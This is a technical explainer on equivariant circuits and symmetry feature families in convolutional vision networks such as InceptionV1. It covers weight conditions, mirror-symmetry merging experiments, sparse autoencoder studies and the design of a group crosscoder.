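The simplest equivariant circuits turn invariant features into equivariant ones. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. The network could have built them by combining earlier features that already had a direction, or by placing directionless features on opposite sides.

The weights support the second explanation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* first examines one neuron, mixed3a 110, and its inputs from the layer conv2d2. Most of the input neurons fall into two clusters. One cluster excites the detector from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the opposite. The paper finds the same two clusters behind every detector in the family, with only the spatial arrangement changing. One cluster responds to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones.

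To check that the clusters were real, the investigators applied a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. For each detector b, it approximates the weight from neuron a at position p as

W(a, p → b) ≈ s(p)·h(a) + r(p)·l(a).

The nonnegative numbers h(a) and l(a) give the share of neuron a in a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor, and are the same for all the detectors. The spatial patterns s and r can take either sign and differ between detectors. They turned out to be nearly opposite, with r(p) ≈ −s(p), so each detector roughly computes the sum over positions of s(p) times the difference between the fine detail and the coarse detail at p. Rotating s produces another member of the family. The weight condition requires this when the inputs are invariant, because T changes the position of an input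 but not its identity.

A two-part factorisation always returns two factors, whether or not they are meaningful. To test these factors, the researchers drew patches containing a single frequency and rotated them to different angles. Each factor responded to the frequency range its name implies, mostly regardless of angle. The factors may have come out so cleanly partly because InceptionV1's connections from conv2d2 to mixed3a pass through a narrow intermediate step that itself resembles a factorisation. However, the researchers found similar factors, with nearly opposite spatial patterns, in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, some of which have no such bottleneck. This is the best evidence that an equivariant circuit, and not just a family of features, recurs across networks.

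The account has at least one known exception. Neuron 181 in conv2d2 already responds to a contrast between textures, so it has a direction. If the detector mixed3a:70 used that direction, the weights between the two neurons should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, neuron 181 contributes much as ordinary high-frequency neurons do.

Circuits of this type can also produce mirrored pairs of features. A detector for a human beside an animal is excited by human detectors on one side and inhibited by them on the other. Dog detectors mostly have the reverse effect, and both patterns are flipped in the other detector of the pair.

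### Combining the copies again

The network can also build invariant features from equivariant ones by using the same arrangement in reverse. In one circuit that Olah and colleagues traced, several colour contrast detectors for green beside purple feed into neurons that respond to a green centre in a purple surround or a purple centre in a green one.

A green disc on a purple background has purple to the left of green at its left edge and purple above green at its top edge. A detector for the whole disc can therefore use each contrast detector at the part of the rim where its orientation fits. Since the output doesn't change under rotation, T(b) = b and the condition becomes W(a → b) = W(T(a) → b). Every contrast detector should have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match its own orientation. Olah and colleagues found this rotation and point out that the pattern is the same as in the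 high-low frequency circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

Sometimes one arrangement directly follows the other. The network combines a general colour factor with a black-and-white factor to make oriented detectors for colour beside black and white. It then combines those detectors into neurons that detect a coloured centre in a black-and-white surround, or the reverse. Curve detectors also feed circle detectors in the same general pattern at several sizes, with small early curves forming a small circle detector and large later curves forming a large one.

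The invariance can be partial. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the network's second layer that combine striped edge filters with their negatives, in which dark and light are swapped. These neurons ignore which side of an edge is dark but still prefer an orientation. High-low frequency detectors are combined in a similar way. Neuron 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical object boundaries, responds to a change in frequency across a vertical line whichever side has the finer detail. Of the twenty neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

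The dog-head circuit reaches invariance by the most elaborate route. Separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads run through three layers and inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them, before later neurons combine them. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". At the last step, the weights for the two kinds of head extend from the centre in opposite directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point. The network could have used a cruder method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. It does have some more direct connections from these parts to the later head detectors, so the mirrored pathways are not the only route.

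Editing the network can test whether it depends on them. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The direct connections evidently did not make up for the loss. The talk gives no error rates, and without one for left-facing animals, it is hard to tell how specific the damage was.

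### Curves to curves, and a circulant matrix

Circuits between two equivariant families are harder to interpret because the responses of both families change when the image rotates. In the curve circuit, simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer feed the curve detectors in mixed3b. Each connection between two neurons is a 5×5 patch of weights, with one weight for each relative position.

The patch of weights between an early and a late detector with the same orientation contains a curve of strong positive weights surrounded by zeros and small negative values. So at each point along the late detector's preferred curve, an early detector for a small tangent curve excites it. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it at every point along the curve. If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two are better aligned.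 The patch rotates with the late detector's orientation.

Olah and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. Suppose a single number summarises each patch: 5 for the same orientation, −1 for a difference of a quarter turn and −3 for the opposite orientation. (The numbers are invented, but the signs follow the real circuit.) A network stores its neurons in no particular order, so the weight matrix might look like this:

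| | Early 90° | Early 0° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 180° | −1 | −3 | 5 | −1 |
| Late 0° | −1 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| Late 270° | −3 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Late 90° | 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Sorting both families by orientation gives:

| | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 0° | 5 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Late 90° | −1 | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| Late 180° | −3 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
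| Late 270° | −1 | −3 | −1 | 5 |

Each row is now the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the matrix circulant. It is the weight condition for the group of quarter turns, since each entry depends only on the difference between the two orientations. The symmetry reduces the sixteen 5×5 patches to four distinct ones, each appearing in four rotated versions.

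If the early detectors respond with 9, 3, 0 and 1, the sorted matrix gives 41, 3, −31 and −13, which ReLU turns into 41, 3, 0 and 0. After a quarter turn of the image, the early responses are 1, 9, 3 and 0, and the late ones are 0, 41, 3 and 0. The output has shifted by one place, as equivariance requires. The inhibition also sharpens the tuning. The strongest response is three times the next strongest in the early layer and nearly fourteen times in the late one.

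Olah and colleagues chose these four detectors for their even spacing and clean weights. The full family of ten has uneven gaps, so no ordering makes its matrix exactly circulant. The researchers also selected the neurons in a similar circuit for hue. These neurons excite later neurons that respond to the same hue, inhibit those that respond to a slightly different hue and have almost no effect on those that respond to distant hues. Other neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights.

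A circuit's type can depend on the transformation. Colour contrasts across a horizontal boundary excite horizontal line detectors, and contrasts across a vertical boundary inhibit them. For vertical line detectors, the effects are reversed. All hues have the same effect, so the circuit preserves orientation but discards hue.

### Two attempts to rebuild the features

Researchers who infer an algorithm from selected weights can fool themselves, because the weights they leave out may matter. *Curve Circuits* therefore tests its inferred algorithm by implementing it in a hand-written network. The network builds rough line detectors from striped edge filters, then detectors for lines and early curves, and finally curve detectors. At each stage, positive weights run along the tangent of the shape. A small Python program set the weights and, according to Olah, filled in hundreds of neurons over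 five layers. The network has about 50,000 parameters, far too many to tune individually.

The hand-written network's curve detectors respond to drawn curves much as the learned ones do, so the rules the researchers read from the weights are enough to produce a family of curve detectors. But this doesn't prove that the learned network uses nothing else. The learned detectors have many smaller weights whose purpose nobody has identified, and they tolerate changes in colour and texture that the hand-written ones do not. Some of the unexplained weights may provide that tolerance. The test also can't show how symmetric the learned weights are, because the hand-written families are rotated copies by design.

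Olah and colleagues trained a network in which they forced half the neurons into 16 rotated copies, and it met the weight condition exactly. The network learned counterparts of the natural detectors for curves, boundaries, parted fur and sharp protruding curves, which supports the view that those families are variations on one template.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the circuits. It compared pictures of what excites the neurons, not the weights that connect them, so the same features could have arisen through different wiring. Nobody had tuned the network, so its very poor accuracy isn't evidence against exact symmetry, but the experiment also cannot show that these features would support a good classifier.

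### A whole network and its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl asked whether the weight condition holds throughout a network, not just in selected circuits. They conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on images that are as likely to appear mirrored as not will be close to group-equivariant under the right pairing of neurons. Within each layer, a neuron would either have a mirrored partner or be its own mirror image.

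They derive this from an earlier conjecture by Entezari and colleagues. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. The conjecture is that two separately trained networks usually differ by little more than such a reordering. Once the neurons are matched, averaging the two networks' weights should produce a network that works almost as well as either.

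Bökman and Kahl apply this to a network and its reflection. Take a network at the start of training and make a copy with every filter flipped left to right. Train the original on a sequence of images and the copy on the mirrored sequence. The copy remains an exact reflection throughout, apart from small effects in layers that skip positions. If mirrored images are equally likely, the copy is also just as likely an outcome of training as the original. By the earlier conjecture, then, some permutation of neurons should nearly align the two. Writing ψ for the filters of one layer, τ for the flip, and P₀ and P₁ for the permutations of the layer's inputs and outputs,

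τ(ψ) ≈ P₁ψP₀ᵀ.

When each permutation only swaps partners, so that applying it twice changes nothing, this is the weight condition W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)) for the whole layer. The derivation doesn't guarantee such swaps. Bökman and Kahl consider them natural, but note that several nearly identical filters could disrupt the pairing. The argument also works for quarter turns if the images are equally likely at each angle. Ordinary photographs are not, so the argument gives no reason to expect the rotated families of InceptionV1.

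To test the conjecture, they compared the activations of each network with those of its reflection and paired the most similar neurons. They then averaged the two sets of weights and measured

barrier = (A − M) / A,

where A is the average accuracy of the two networks and M is the accuracy of the merged one. If every filter has an exact mirrored partner, the aligned reflection is identical to the original and averaging changes nothing. If the partners don't match, averaging blends different filters and accuracy falls. A correction after merging restored the typical range of each neuron's activations.

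The main experiments used VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10, a set of small labelled photographs. Bökman and Kahl trained 24 networks of each kind and kept 18 to 24 after discarding failed runs. Some networks had an extra penalty during training for giving different outputs to an image and its reflection. The invariance error in the table is the size of that difference relative to the size of the outputs.

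| VGG11 network | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier with own reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Trained with mirrored images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| With penalty after the first fifth of training | 90.2% | 0.13 | 1.3% |
| With penalty throughout | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Mirror symmetry built in | 89.9% | Almost 0 | 0.1% |

The penalised networks come very close to the built-in symmetry. In one of them, each of the 64 first-layer filters is left-right symmetric or has a mirrored twin, and the 128 second-layer filters pair up almost as well. A network trained with mirrored images but no penalty has the same arrangement, but its twins match less exactly.

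For networks trained without a penalty, however, the numbers are weaker evidence of symmetry than the pictures. Merging two different networks trained with mirrored images gives a barrier of 5.1%, compared with 4.0% for merging one with its own reflection, so an ordinary VGG11 is only slightly closer to its mirror image than to an unrelated network. The gap is much wider for penalised networks, where the barriers are 3.7% and 0.2% respectively.

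The built-in network has half as many parameters as the ordinary one and matches it to within a fraction of a percentage point, but doesn't surpass it. Its first layer must learn its filters in pairs, even when a filter is already symmetric, so it wastes some of its capacity on duplicates. The ordinary networks seem to learn a mixture of symmetric filters and pairs. Bökman and Kahl tried building in such a mixture, but their preliminary attempts worked no better.

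The evidence from ResNet50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, is stronger for ordinary training. Merging the network with its reflection reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for one standard training recipe and 4.4 for another, whereas Jordan and colleagues had reported a loss of 20 points for merging two separately trained ResNet50s. With the penalty, the barrier fell to 0.5%. Most of the remaining barrier seems to come from the image width of 224 pixels, because a layer that skips every second position cannot treat left and right alike when the width is even. With images 225 pixels wide, the barrier for a network trained with the penalty was below 0.01%.

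Four networks trained without labels are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. They were trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of an image, including mirrored ones, and three of the four had lower invariance errors than either ordinary network. Yet merging them with their reflections lowered their accuracy by 6 to 12.5 points, which Bökman and Kahl call curious. Such networks may be harder to merge with anything, and merging separately trained pairs would have tested this. The matching procedure adds further uncertainty. It sometimes mispaired neurons even in networks with built-in symmetry, mainly because many of their filters were zero.

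Bökman and Kahl also prove that if a two-layer network with square, invertible weight matrices is equivariant, its hidden layer must be equivariant too. This is not true of networks in general, and an equivariant hidden layer can even make a network less accurate. Consider a network with one hidden ReLU neuron that has to compute |x|, which is the same for x and −x. If the hidden layer is equivariant, its single neuron must ignore the sign of x, which it can do only by always outputting zero. The asymmetric network ReLU(x) is correct for every positive x, so it has half the average error of the equivariant one. With two hidden neurons, an equivariant network can compute |x| exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

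Their more realistic counterexample concerns features that always appear together. Suppose every image in a class contains both a shape and its mirror image. A network that detects the shape in only one orientation will classify all these images correctly, mirrored or not, without learning the mirrored shape. Round objects come close to this, because a complete outline contains curves at every orientation. A copy may therefore be missing from a feature family because the network didn't need it, rather than because the researchers failed to find it.

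## What sparse autoencoders add to the families

Superposition could explain both the gaps in orientation between the ten curve detectors of mixed3b and the existence of double curve detectors. When a detector for some orientation is missing, tests on single neurons cannot show whether the network spread it over several neurons or never learned it. A sparse autoencoder can help because it can find features represented by combinations of neurons.

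### Training on the early layers

Gorton trained SAEs on the five early-vision layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ImageNet photographs. The dictionary for the first layer had twice as many entries as the layer had neurons. The ratio was four for the next two layers and eight for mixed3a and mixed3b. Each photograph produces a grid of activation vectors, but most positions in the grid show backgrounds and produce only small activations. To save computing time, Gorton sampled ten positions per photograph, in proportion to the size of their activations. Training used about 5 billion vectors, counting repeats.

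From mixed3a onwards, each InceptionV1 layer joins the outputs of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton also saved time by training on only one branch in each of the two deepest layers, the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Earlier work had found that the curve detectors were concentrated in the 5×5 branch, and Gorton expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best.

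To interpret a feature, Gorton used feature visualisations and random photographs from across its activation range, as in the earlier work on neurons.

### Curves in the gaps

To look for missing curve detectors, Gorton reused the drawn curves from the work on neurons. Gorton ran each drawing through the network, used the SAE's encoder to convert the resulting activations into feature strengths, and plotted those strengths as radial tuning curves. A gap on the plot is a range of directions without a lobe.

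Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve neurons. This is a useful check, because an SAE that failed to recover the network's best-understood neurons would be a poor guide to new features. Other features had lobes in the gaps, at orientations where no neuron responded. Gorton reports that these features filled several gaps. In a later comparison, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes SAE features as filling most of them.

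This result has two possible explanations. Suppose neurons tuned to 0 and 60 degrees both respond weakly to a curve at 30 degrees. The network may have a separate 30-degree detector in superposition, which the SAE recovered. Alternatively, the two neighbouring neurons may already encode the orientations between them, and the SAE may have just given one of their joint activation patterns its own dictionary entry. Tests with drawn curves cannot distinguish these explanations, since both predict a lobe at 30 degrees.

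Either way, the layer carries information about curves in the gap. The SAE's encoder performs the same kind of calculation as a neuron in the next layer, so the next layer could detect those curves too. The number of members in the family remains uncertain.

### The double curve neuron

An SAE can also break a neuron into features. Each feature's dictionary vector has one entry per neuron, and the features with the largest entries for a neuron contribute most to it.

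Gorton applied this to neuron 359 in mixed3b, one of the double curve detectors. The neuron breaks down mainly into three features. Two of them each detect a curve in a single orientation, as one would expect if two members of the curve family shared the neuron. The third is a double curve detector. Gorton suspected that this feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

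A small example with invented numbers shows why the penalty would have this effect. Suppose that three neurons respond with (3, 4, 0) to a left-hand curve and (3, 0, 4) to a right-hand one, so the first is a double curve neuron. One dictionary could contain both patterns whole. Each has length 5, so the penalty for either curve is 5λ. Another dictionary could contain the shared part (3, 0, 0) and the two remainders, (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). It reconstructs both curves equally well, but each curve needs two features, so the penalty rises to 3λ + 4λ = 7λ. When λ is small, the difference hardly affects the loss, and training may end with a mixture of the two solutions. A larger λ pushes the SAE towards the whole patterns, and the shared feature shrinks.

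The result fits this account and suggests that the double feature was left over from an imperfect decomposition. With a higher penalty, the double feature weakened while the single-curve features grew, so they appear to have taken over what it had been explaining. The weakening alone would mean little, because a higher penalty tends to reduce feature strengths in general.

However, the two whole patterns incur a smaller penalty whether or not the network computes a separate double curve signal and uses it in later layers. To rule out such a signal, one would have to examine how later neurons use neuron 359.

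If the decomposition is right, it removes an exception from the curve family by splitting a two-lobed neuron into two features with one lobe each. The neuron doesn't fit into a permutation of curve detectors because rotating the image moves both lobes at once, but the two separate features can fit.

Other neurons show similar mixing. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not categorise, contributes to brightness-gradient features at several orientations, which belong to one family, and to features for colour contrast and complex striped patterns, which belong to others. In mixed3b, neuron 376 detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE separates it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation, whereas someone sorting neurons by hand would have to put it in one family or the other.

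Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents these cases as examples. Gorton senses that they reflect a more general trend but does not try to defend this systematically. The paper doesn't report how many curve features there are or how many neurons split cleanly, and it doesn't trace the weights between features. It extends the evidence from tuning curves to directions across several neurons, but it doesn't establish whether the new members of the curve family also have rotated weights like the old ones.

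### Across branches and into later layers

Gorton later trained SAEs on all the branches of mixed3b together. Contrary to the expectation that each feature would stay within one branch, no feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, some had almost none, and many were probably spread across branches. Curve detectors were still among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

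Gorton argues that the features in the original study remain valid, but that SAEs trained on a single branch must miss others. The original SAE could not have found a curve feature that depends mostly on neurons outside the 5×5 branch, so a gap that remained after that study may still contain a feature.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued the work in the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Bozoukov trained the SAEs on whole layers, using about a billion activation vectors for each SAE, with k = 32 and a dictionary sixteen times the size of the input.

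In the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, Bozoukov found features for animals facing left or right, and for animals on the left or right side of the image. The left-facing and right-facing features fit the earlier observation that mirrored pairs become common in the middle layers of InceptionV1. One circuit resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced through neurons. Separate mixed4b features for left-facing and right-facing animals both feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which feeds mixed4d features for dogs' fur and legs.

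The features for one side of the picture are harder to interpret. In a convolutional network, such a feature could depend on absolute position only through effects at the image border, so it may instead respond to an animal on one side of the patch it covers.

Bozoukov selected these features as examples of what each branch specialises in, but did not test them for symmetry. A direct test would be to flip the photographs and check whether the feature for left-facing animals then responds as strongly as its partner did to the originals. Until that is done, the features are only good candidates for mirrored pairs.

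### Vision transformers

There is little evidence from newer architectures such as vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and update a vector for each patch layer by layer, partly using information from other patches. Most SAE studies of these networks have concentrated on late layers, where rotated copies of a feature would be hardest to find if transformers resemble InceptionV1.

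The main exception is Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They trained SAEs on every layer of three transformers: one trained on labelled images, one on images paired with text (CLIP), and one on images without labels (DINOv2). People then examined 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the SAE features in every layer as easier to interpret than the neurons.

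Kim and colleagues found curve detectors in the second layer of the transformer trained on labels. Each detector's radial tuning curve points to a particular angle, and together the curves cover the whole range, which the researchers describe as a form of rotational equivariance. This is the clearest sign so far that the curve family is not unique to convolutional networks. But the tuning curves come from only one of the three transformers, and the study does not measure how closely the detectors match one another in shape or spacing.

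Kim and colleagues also traced the inputs of one detector, which responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour contrast features in the earliest layer feed a line detector, which feeds a simpler curve detector. The upper-curve detector then combines lines and curves. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from contrasts and lines in a similar way. The method only estimates each feature's influence, using gradients. The example also covers a single orientation, so it does not show whether detectors at other angles have rotated versions of the same circuit.

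Transformers handle position differently from convolutional networks. In the transformer's early layers, some features respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole grid. These features depend on positional encodings, the numbers that mark where each patch lies. Shifting the picture does not move these encodings, so it should not move the response from one feature to the next, even though the features look like a family of shifted copies.

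The patch grid also prevents some features from being equivariant to shifts of a few pixels. For example, one early feature detects an L-shaped corner that fits within one patch but misses the same corner when it is split between patches.

There appear to be no comparable reports of hue families or mirrored pairs among SAE features in CLIP or DINO models. Fel and colleagues analysed DINOv3 using a method related to SAEs and found features that track lighting and shadows, but lighting changes are not a group of transformations that one can apply to any image. The evidence for symmetry families in vision transformers therefore comes mainly from one set of curve detectors.

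### One entry for every orientation

Even when an SAE finds all the members of a family, it lists them as separate, unlinked entries. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) argue that this makes the true features harder to identify, because the SAE must separate what is in the image from how it has been transformed.

Erdogan and Lucic illustrated the problem with artificial activations in 16 dimensions, built from up to 32 known features that each appear in four orientations. They compared standard SAEs, including a version with four times as many entries, with SAEs trained to give the same feature strengths for every orientation of an input. As the features became more crowded, the symmetric SAEs recovered the true ones more accurately, even though their reconstructions were worse. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that standard SAEs learn directions that match no true feature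 but help reconstruct unrelated inputs. The data suited the symmetric SAEs because Erdogan and Lucic generated it under the same assumptions. Still, the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right rotated copies.

The number of copies may also depend on the SAE. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle, which can stand for a continuous property such as orientation. In SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 entries, different entries responded on different arcs of the circle. The loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of entries.

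This happens because of the sparsity penalty. A point that coincides with a dictionary vector of length 1 needs one feature, with a penalty of λ. A point halfway between two such vectors, an angle δ apart, needs equal amounts of both, and reconstructing it exactly gives a penalty of λ/cos(δ/2). For the same circle, this is 1.41λ with 4 evenly spaced dictionary vectors, 1.08λ with 8, and 1.01λ with 24. Adding vectors therefore lowers the penalty for in-between points, but by less each time.

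*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), whose experiments include the language model Llama 3.1 8B, reports the same kind of division. It finds features that respond to limited ranges of a continuous property, much like neurons with tuning curves. For InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that SAEs use separate entries for different ranges of orientation, whereas a method that learns small groups of directions can cover every orientation with one group.

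Michaud and colleagues found that when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the loss levelled off early and larger dictionaries did not divide the circle more finely. They leave open which case better describes real networks. Gorton's curve study lists one dictionary size for each layer, so it cannot show whether a larger dictionary would have found more curve features.

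Until someone tests this, the number of curve features in a dictionary is a poor measure of how many curve detectors the network has. Their spacing may also be misleading. If an SAE spaces the features unevenly around the circle of orientations, rotating an image won't map each feature exactly onto another, even if the network's own activations change in a perfectly regular way.

### Matching the copies afterwards

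Comparing dictionary vectors directly is not a reliable way to group features into families, because rotated copies of a feature may use largely different neurons and so have almost perpendicular vectors. When Gorton mapped the dictionary vectors of a standard SAE trained on all of mixed3b, the curve detectors showed some internal structure, but the boundaries between families were blurred.

An alternative is to compare how the features behave. In an appendix to the paper on group crosscoders, Gorton describes a method that applies every transformation to every image and records each feature's activations. For feature i, these form a list q, where q(j, k) is the activation on transformation k of image j. If two features are rotated copies of each other, reordering the entries in one list should make it match the other.

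The following invented records, for two images and four quarter turns, show how this works.

| | Image 1: 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Image 2: 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 9, 1, 0, 3 | 0, 2, 6, 1 |
| Feature B | 3, 9, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 6 |
| Feature A, shifted one place within each image | 3, 9, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 6 |

Cosine similarity can measure the match. It is 1 for two lists in exact proportion and 0 for two perpendicular lists. The similarity between A and B is 54/132, or about 0.41, before the shift and 1 after it. The shift must be done separately for each image, because shifting the whole list of eight numbers would move the last activation for image 1 into the record for image 2, where it has no meaning.

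The same comparison can reveal a feature's own symmetry. A line detector's record should match itself after a half turn, while a curve detector's should match itself only after a full turn. For reflections, the reordering also has to reverse the direction of rotation.

The method has weaknesses even when the records are complete. Ordinary photographs include few upside-down scenes, so the features of an SAE trained on them may behave differently on some of the transformed images. And if two curve features are 30 degrees apart, no number of 22.5-degree turns will align them exactly.

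Gorton's main concern is the length of the records. D32 has 16 rotations and 16 reflections, so 100,000 images give 3.2 million numbers for each feature, even with one position per image. A dictionary of 4,000 features has about 8 million pairs, and each pair has 32 possible alignments. Gorton published no results from this approach and turned to the group crosscoder, which moves the most compute-intensive step into training.

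## How a group crosscoder works

The group crosscoder adapts a method from research on language models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that takes several layers of a network as input and reconstructs all of them from one shared set of features. Gorton replaced the layers with rotated and mirrored versions of a single image.

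The original crosscoder was meant to remove duplicate entries for the same feature. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, so a feature can persist through many layers after the model computes it. If researchers train a separate SAE on each layer, the feature gets a new entry for every layer where it persists. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which three features take up 13 entries in separate SAEs but only three in an ideal crosscoder.

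A group crosscoder has separate entries for a curve at 0 degrees and a curve at 90 degrees, as an ordinary SAE does. But each entry also includes a record of how the activations change when the image is transformed, and comparing these records shows which entries are copies of one another.

### One strength and several directions

Let a₁, …, a_L be the activations of L layers for the same input. A crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from all of them,

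f = ReLU(W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + W_L a_L + b),

and uses that list to reconstruct each layer l with its own decoder matrix V_l and constant c_l:

â_l = V_l f + c_l.

A crosscoder feature has one strength for each input but a different direction in each layer. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* describes training a crosscoder as essentially training an SAE on the activation vectors of the layers or models, joined end to end.

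The separate directions matter because a feature may change direction between layers. Yun and colleagues had earlier used one dictionary for all layers, so a feature counted as the same only if it kept the same direction. A crosscoder treats features in different layers as the same if they are active on the same inputs. When Lindsey and colleagues trained one on an 18-layer language model, most features drifted substantially in direction from layer to layer. This flexibility is necessary for rotation because a curve may activate entirely different neurons after a quarter turn.

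With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, but at large training budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Lindsey and colleagues also used crosscoders to compare models, and called all these results preliminary.

### From one photograph to 15,360 numbers

Under D32, with its 16 rotations and 16 reflections, a photograph I has an orbit of 32 images, including the original. InceptionV1 processes each image separately, and Gorton records the activations in mixed3b. At one position, the data are

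x₀ = a(I) and x = [a(gI) for every g in the group],

where a(I) is the activation vector for the original image and x joins the vectors for all 32 versions.

The 32 vectors must describe the same part of the scene. Suppose part of a clock's rim is three steps to the right of the centre in the grid of activations. After a counter-clockwise quarter turn, it is three steps above the centre. If Gorton read the same grid position both times, she would be comparing the rim with whatever had moved into its place. She therefore applies the inverse transformation to each grid of activations, which returns the rim to its original position, and then reads the same coordinates in all 32 grids. This moves the activation vectors around the grid but doesn't change the numbers in them. The rim still excites different neurons in each version, and the crosscoder has to learn this difference.

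A 45-degree turn moves the corners of the scene out of the frame and leaves empty areas in the corners of the new image. In mixed3b the grid has 28 positions on each side, so a corner is almost 20 steps from the centre, while the edge is only 14 steps away. Gorton therefore uses only positions inside a circular mask around the centre, which stays in the frame at every angle.

Gorton samples ten positions within the circle for each photograph, favouring strong activations as in the earlier SAE study. Gorton bases the sampling on the activations for the untransformed image and uses the same ten positions for all 32 versions.

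*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced InceptionV1, gives mixed3b 480 channels, so the crosscoder reads 480 numbers and reconstructs 32 × 480 = 15,360. Training lasted one epoch (one pass through the data). If Gorton used all of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs, training involved about 12.8 million examples and 41 million runs of InceptionV1. The earlier SAEs had trained on nearly 400 times as many examples.

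### Encoding one view and reconstructing the rest

The encoder uses only the activation vector for the untransformed image:

f(x₀) = ReLU(W_e x₀ + b_e).

As in an ordinary SAE, each feature has its own weights (480 of them, in W_e) and a constant (in b_e). The decoder then predicts all 32 activation vectors:

x̂ = W_d f(x₀) + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the dictionary vector of one feature. It has 15,360 entries, which divide into 32 transform blocks of 480. If dᵢ,g is feature i's block for transformation g, the prediction for the image gI is

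x̂_g = b_g + f₁d₁,g + f₂d₂,g + … + f_m d_m,g,

where b_g is the part of b_d for that transformation and m is the number of features. The strengths are the same for every g, so only the blocks and the constants can account for differences between the views. For example, if an upright curve activates a feature with strength 5, its first block might add 5 to the neuron for upright curves. Its block for a quarter turn would then add 5 to the neuron for curves turned by 90 degrees.

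The encoder and the first block together work like an ordinary SAE feature. The architecture does not tie the weights of one feature to those of its rotated copy, so the crosscoder has to learn the two separately and they may not match.

Because the group crosscoder reads a single view, measuring a feature's strength in the trained model takes one run of InceptionV1 instead of 32, and feature visualisation works as it does for an ordinary SAE. Lindsey and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. For a given dictionary size, its performance lagged behind the full crosscoder's by a factor of three to four. Reading a single view may similarly reduce a group crosscoder's performance, though this result comes from the layers of a language model, not from rotated images.

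Training minimises the loss

L = (average over examples of ‖x − x̂‖²) + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x₀)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over all 15,360 numbers. All 32 views count equally, so the untransformed image has only 1/32 of the weight. The second term is the sparsity penalty of an ordinary SAE, except that ‖dᵢ‖ is now the length of all 32 blocks together. Gorton set the penalty's coefficient, λ, to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

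### The cost of covering every view

The sparsity penalty differs from the one Lindsey and colleagues used. They added up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across all layers. Gorton joins all the blocks into one vector and takes its length, which is the square root of the sum of the blocks' squared lengths. The difference is large for features that appear in many views. The table compares the two penalties for a feature whose non-zero blocks each have length 1.

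| Number of non-zero blocks | Sum of the lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 32 | 32 | 5.7 |

With the sum, one feature that covers two views gets the same penalty as two features that each cover one. With the joint length, the penalty is about 1.4 for the single feature and 2 for the pair. Gorton's penalty therefore favours features that span the whole orbit.

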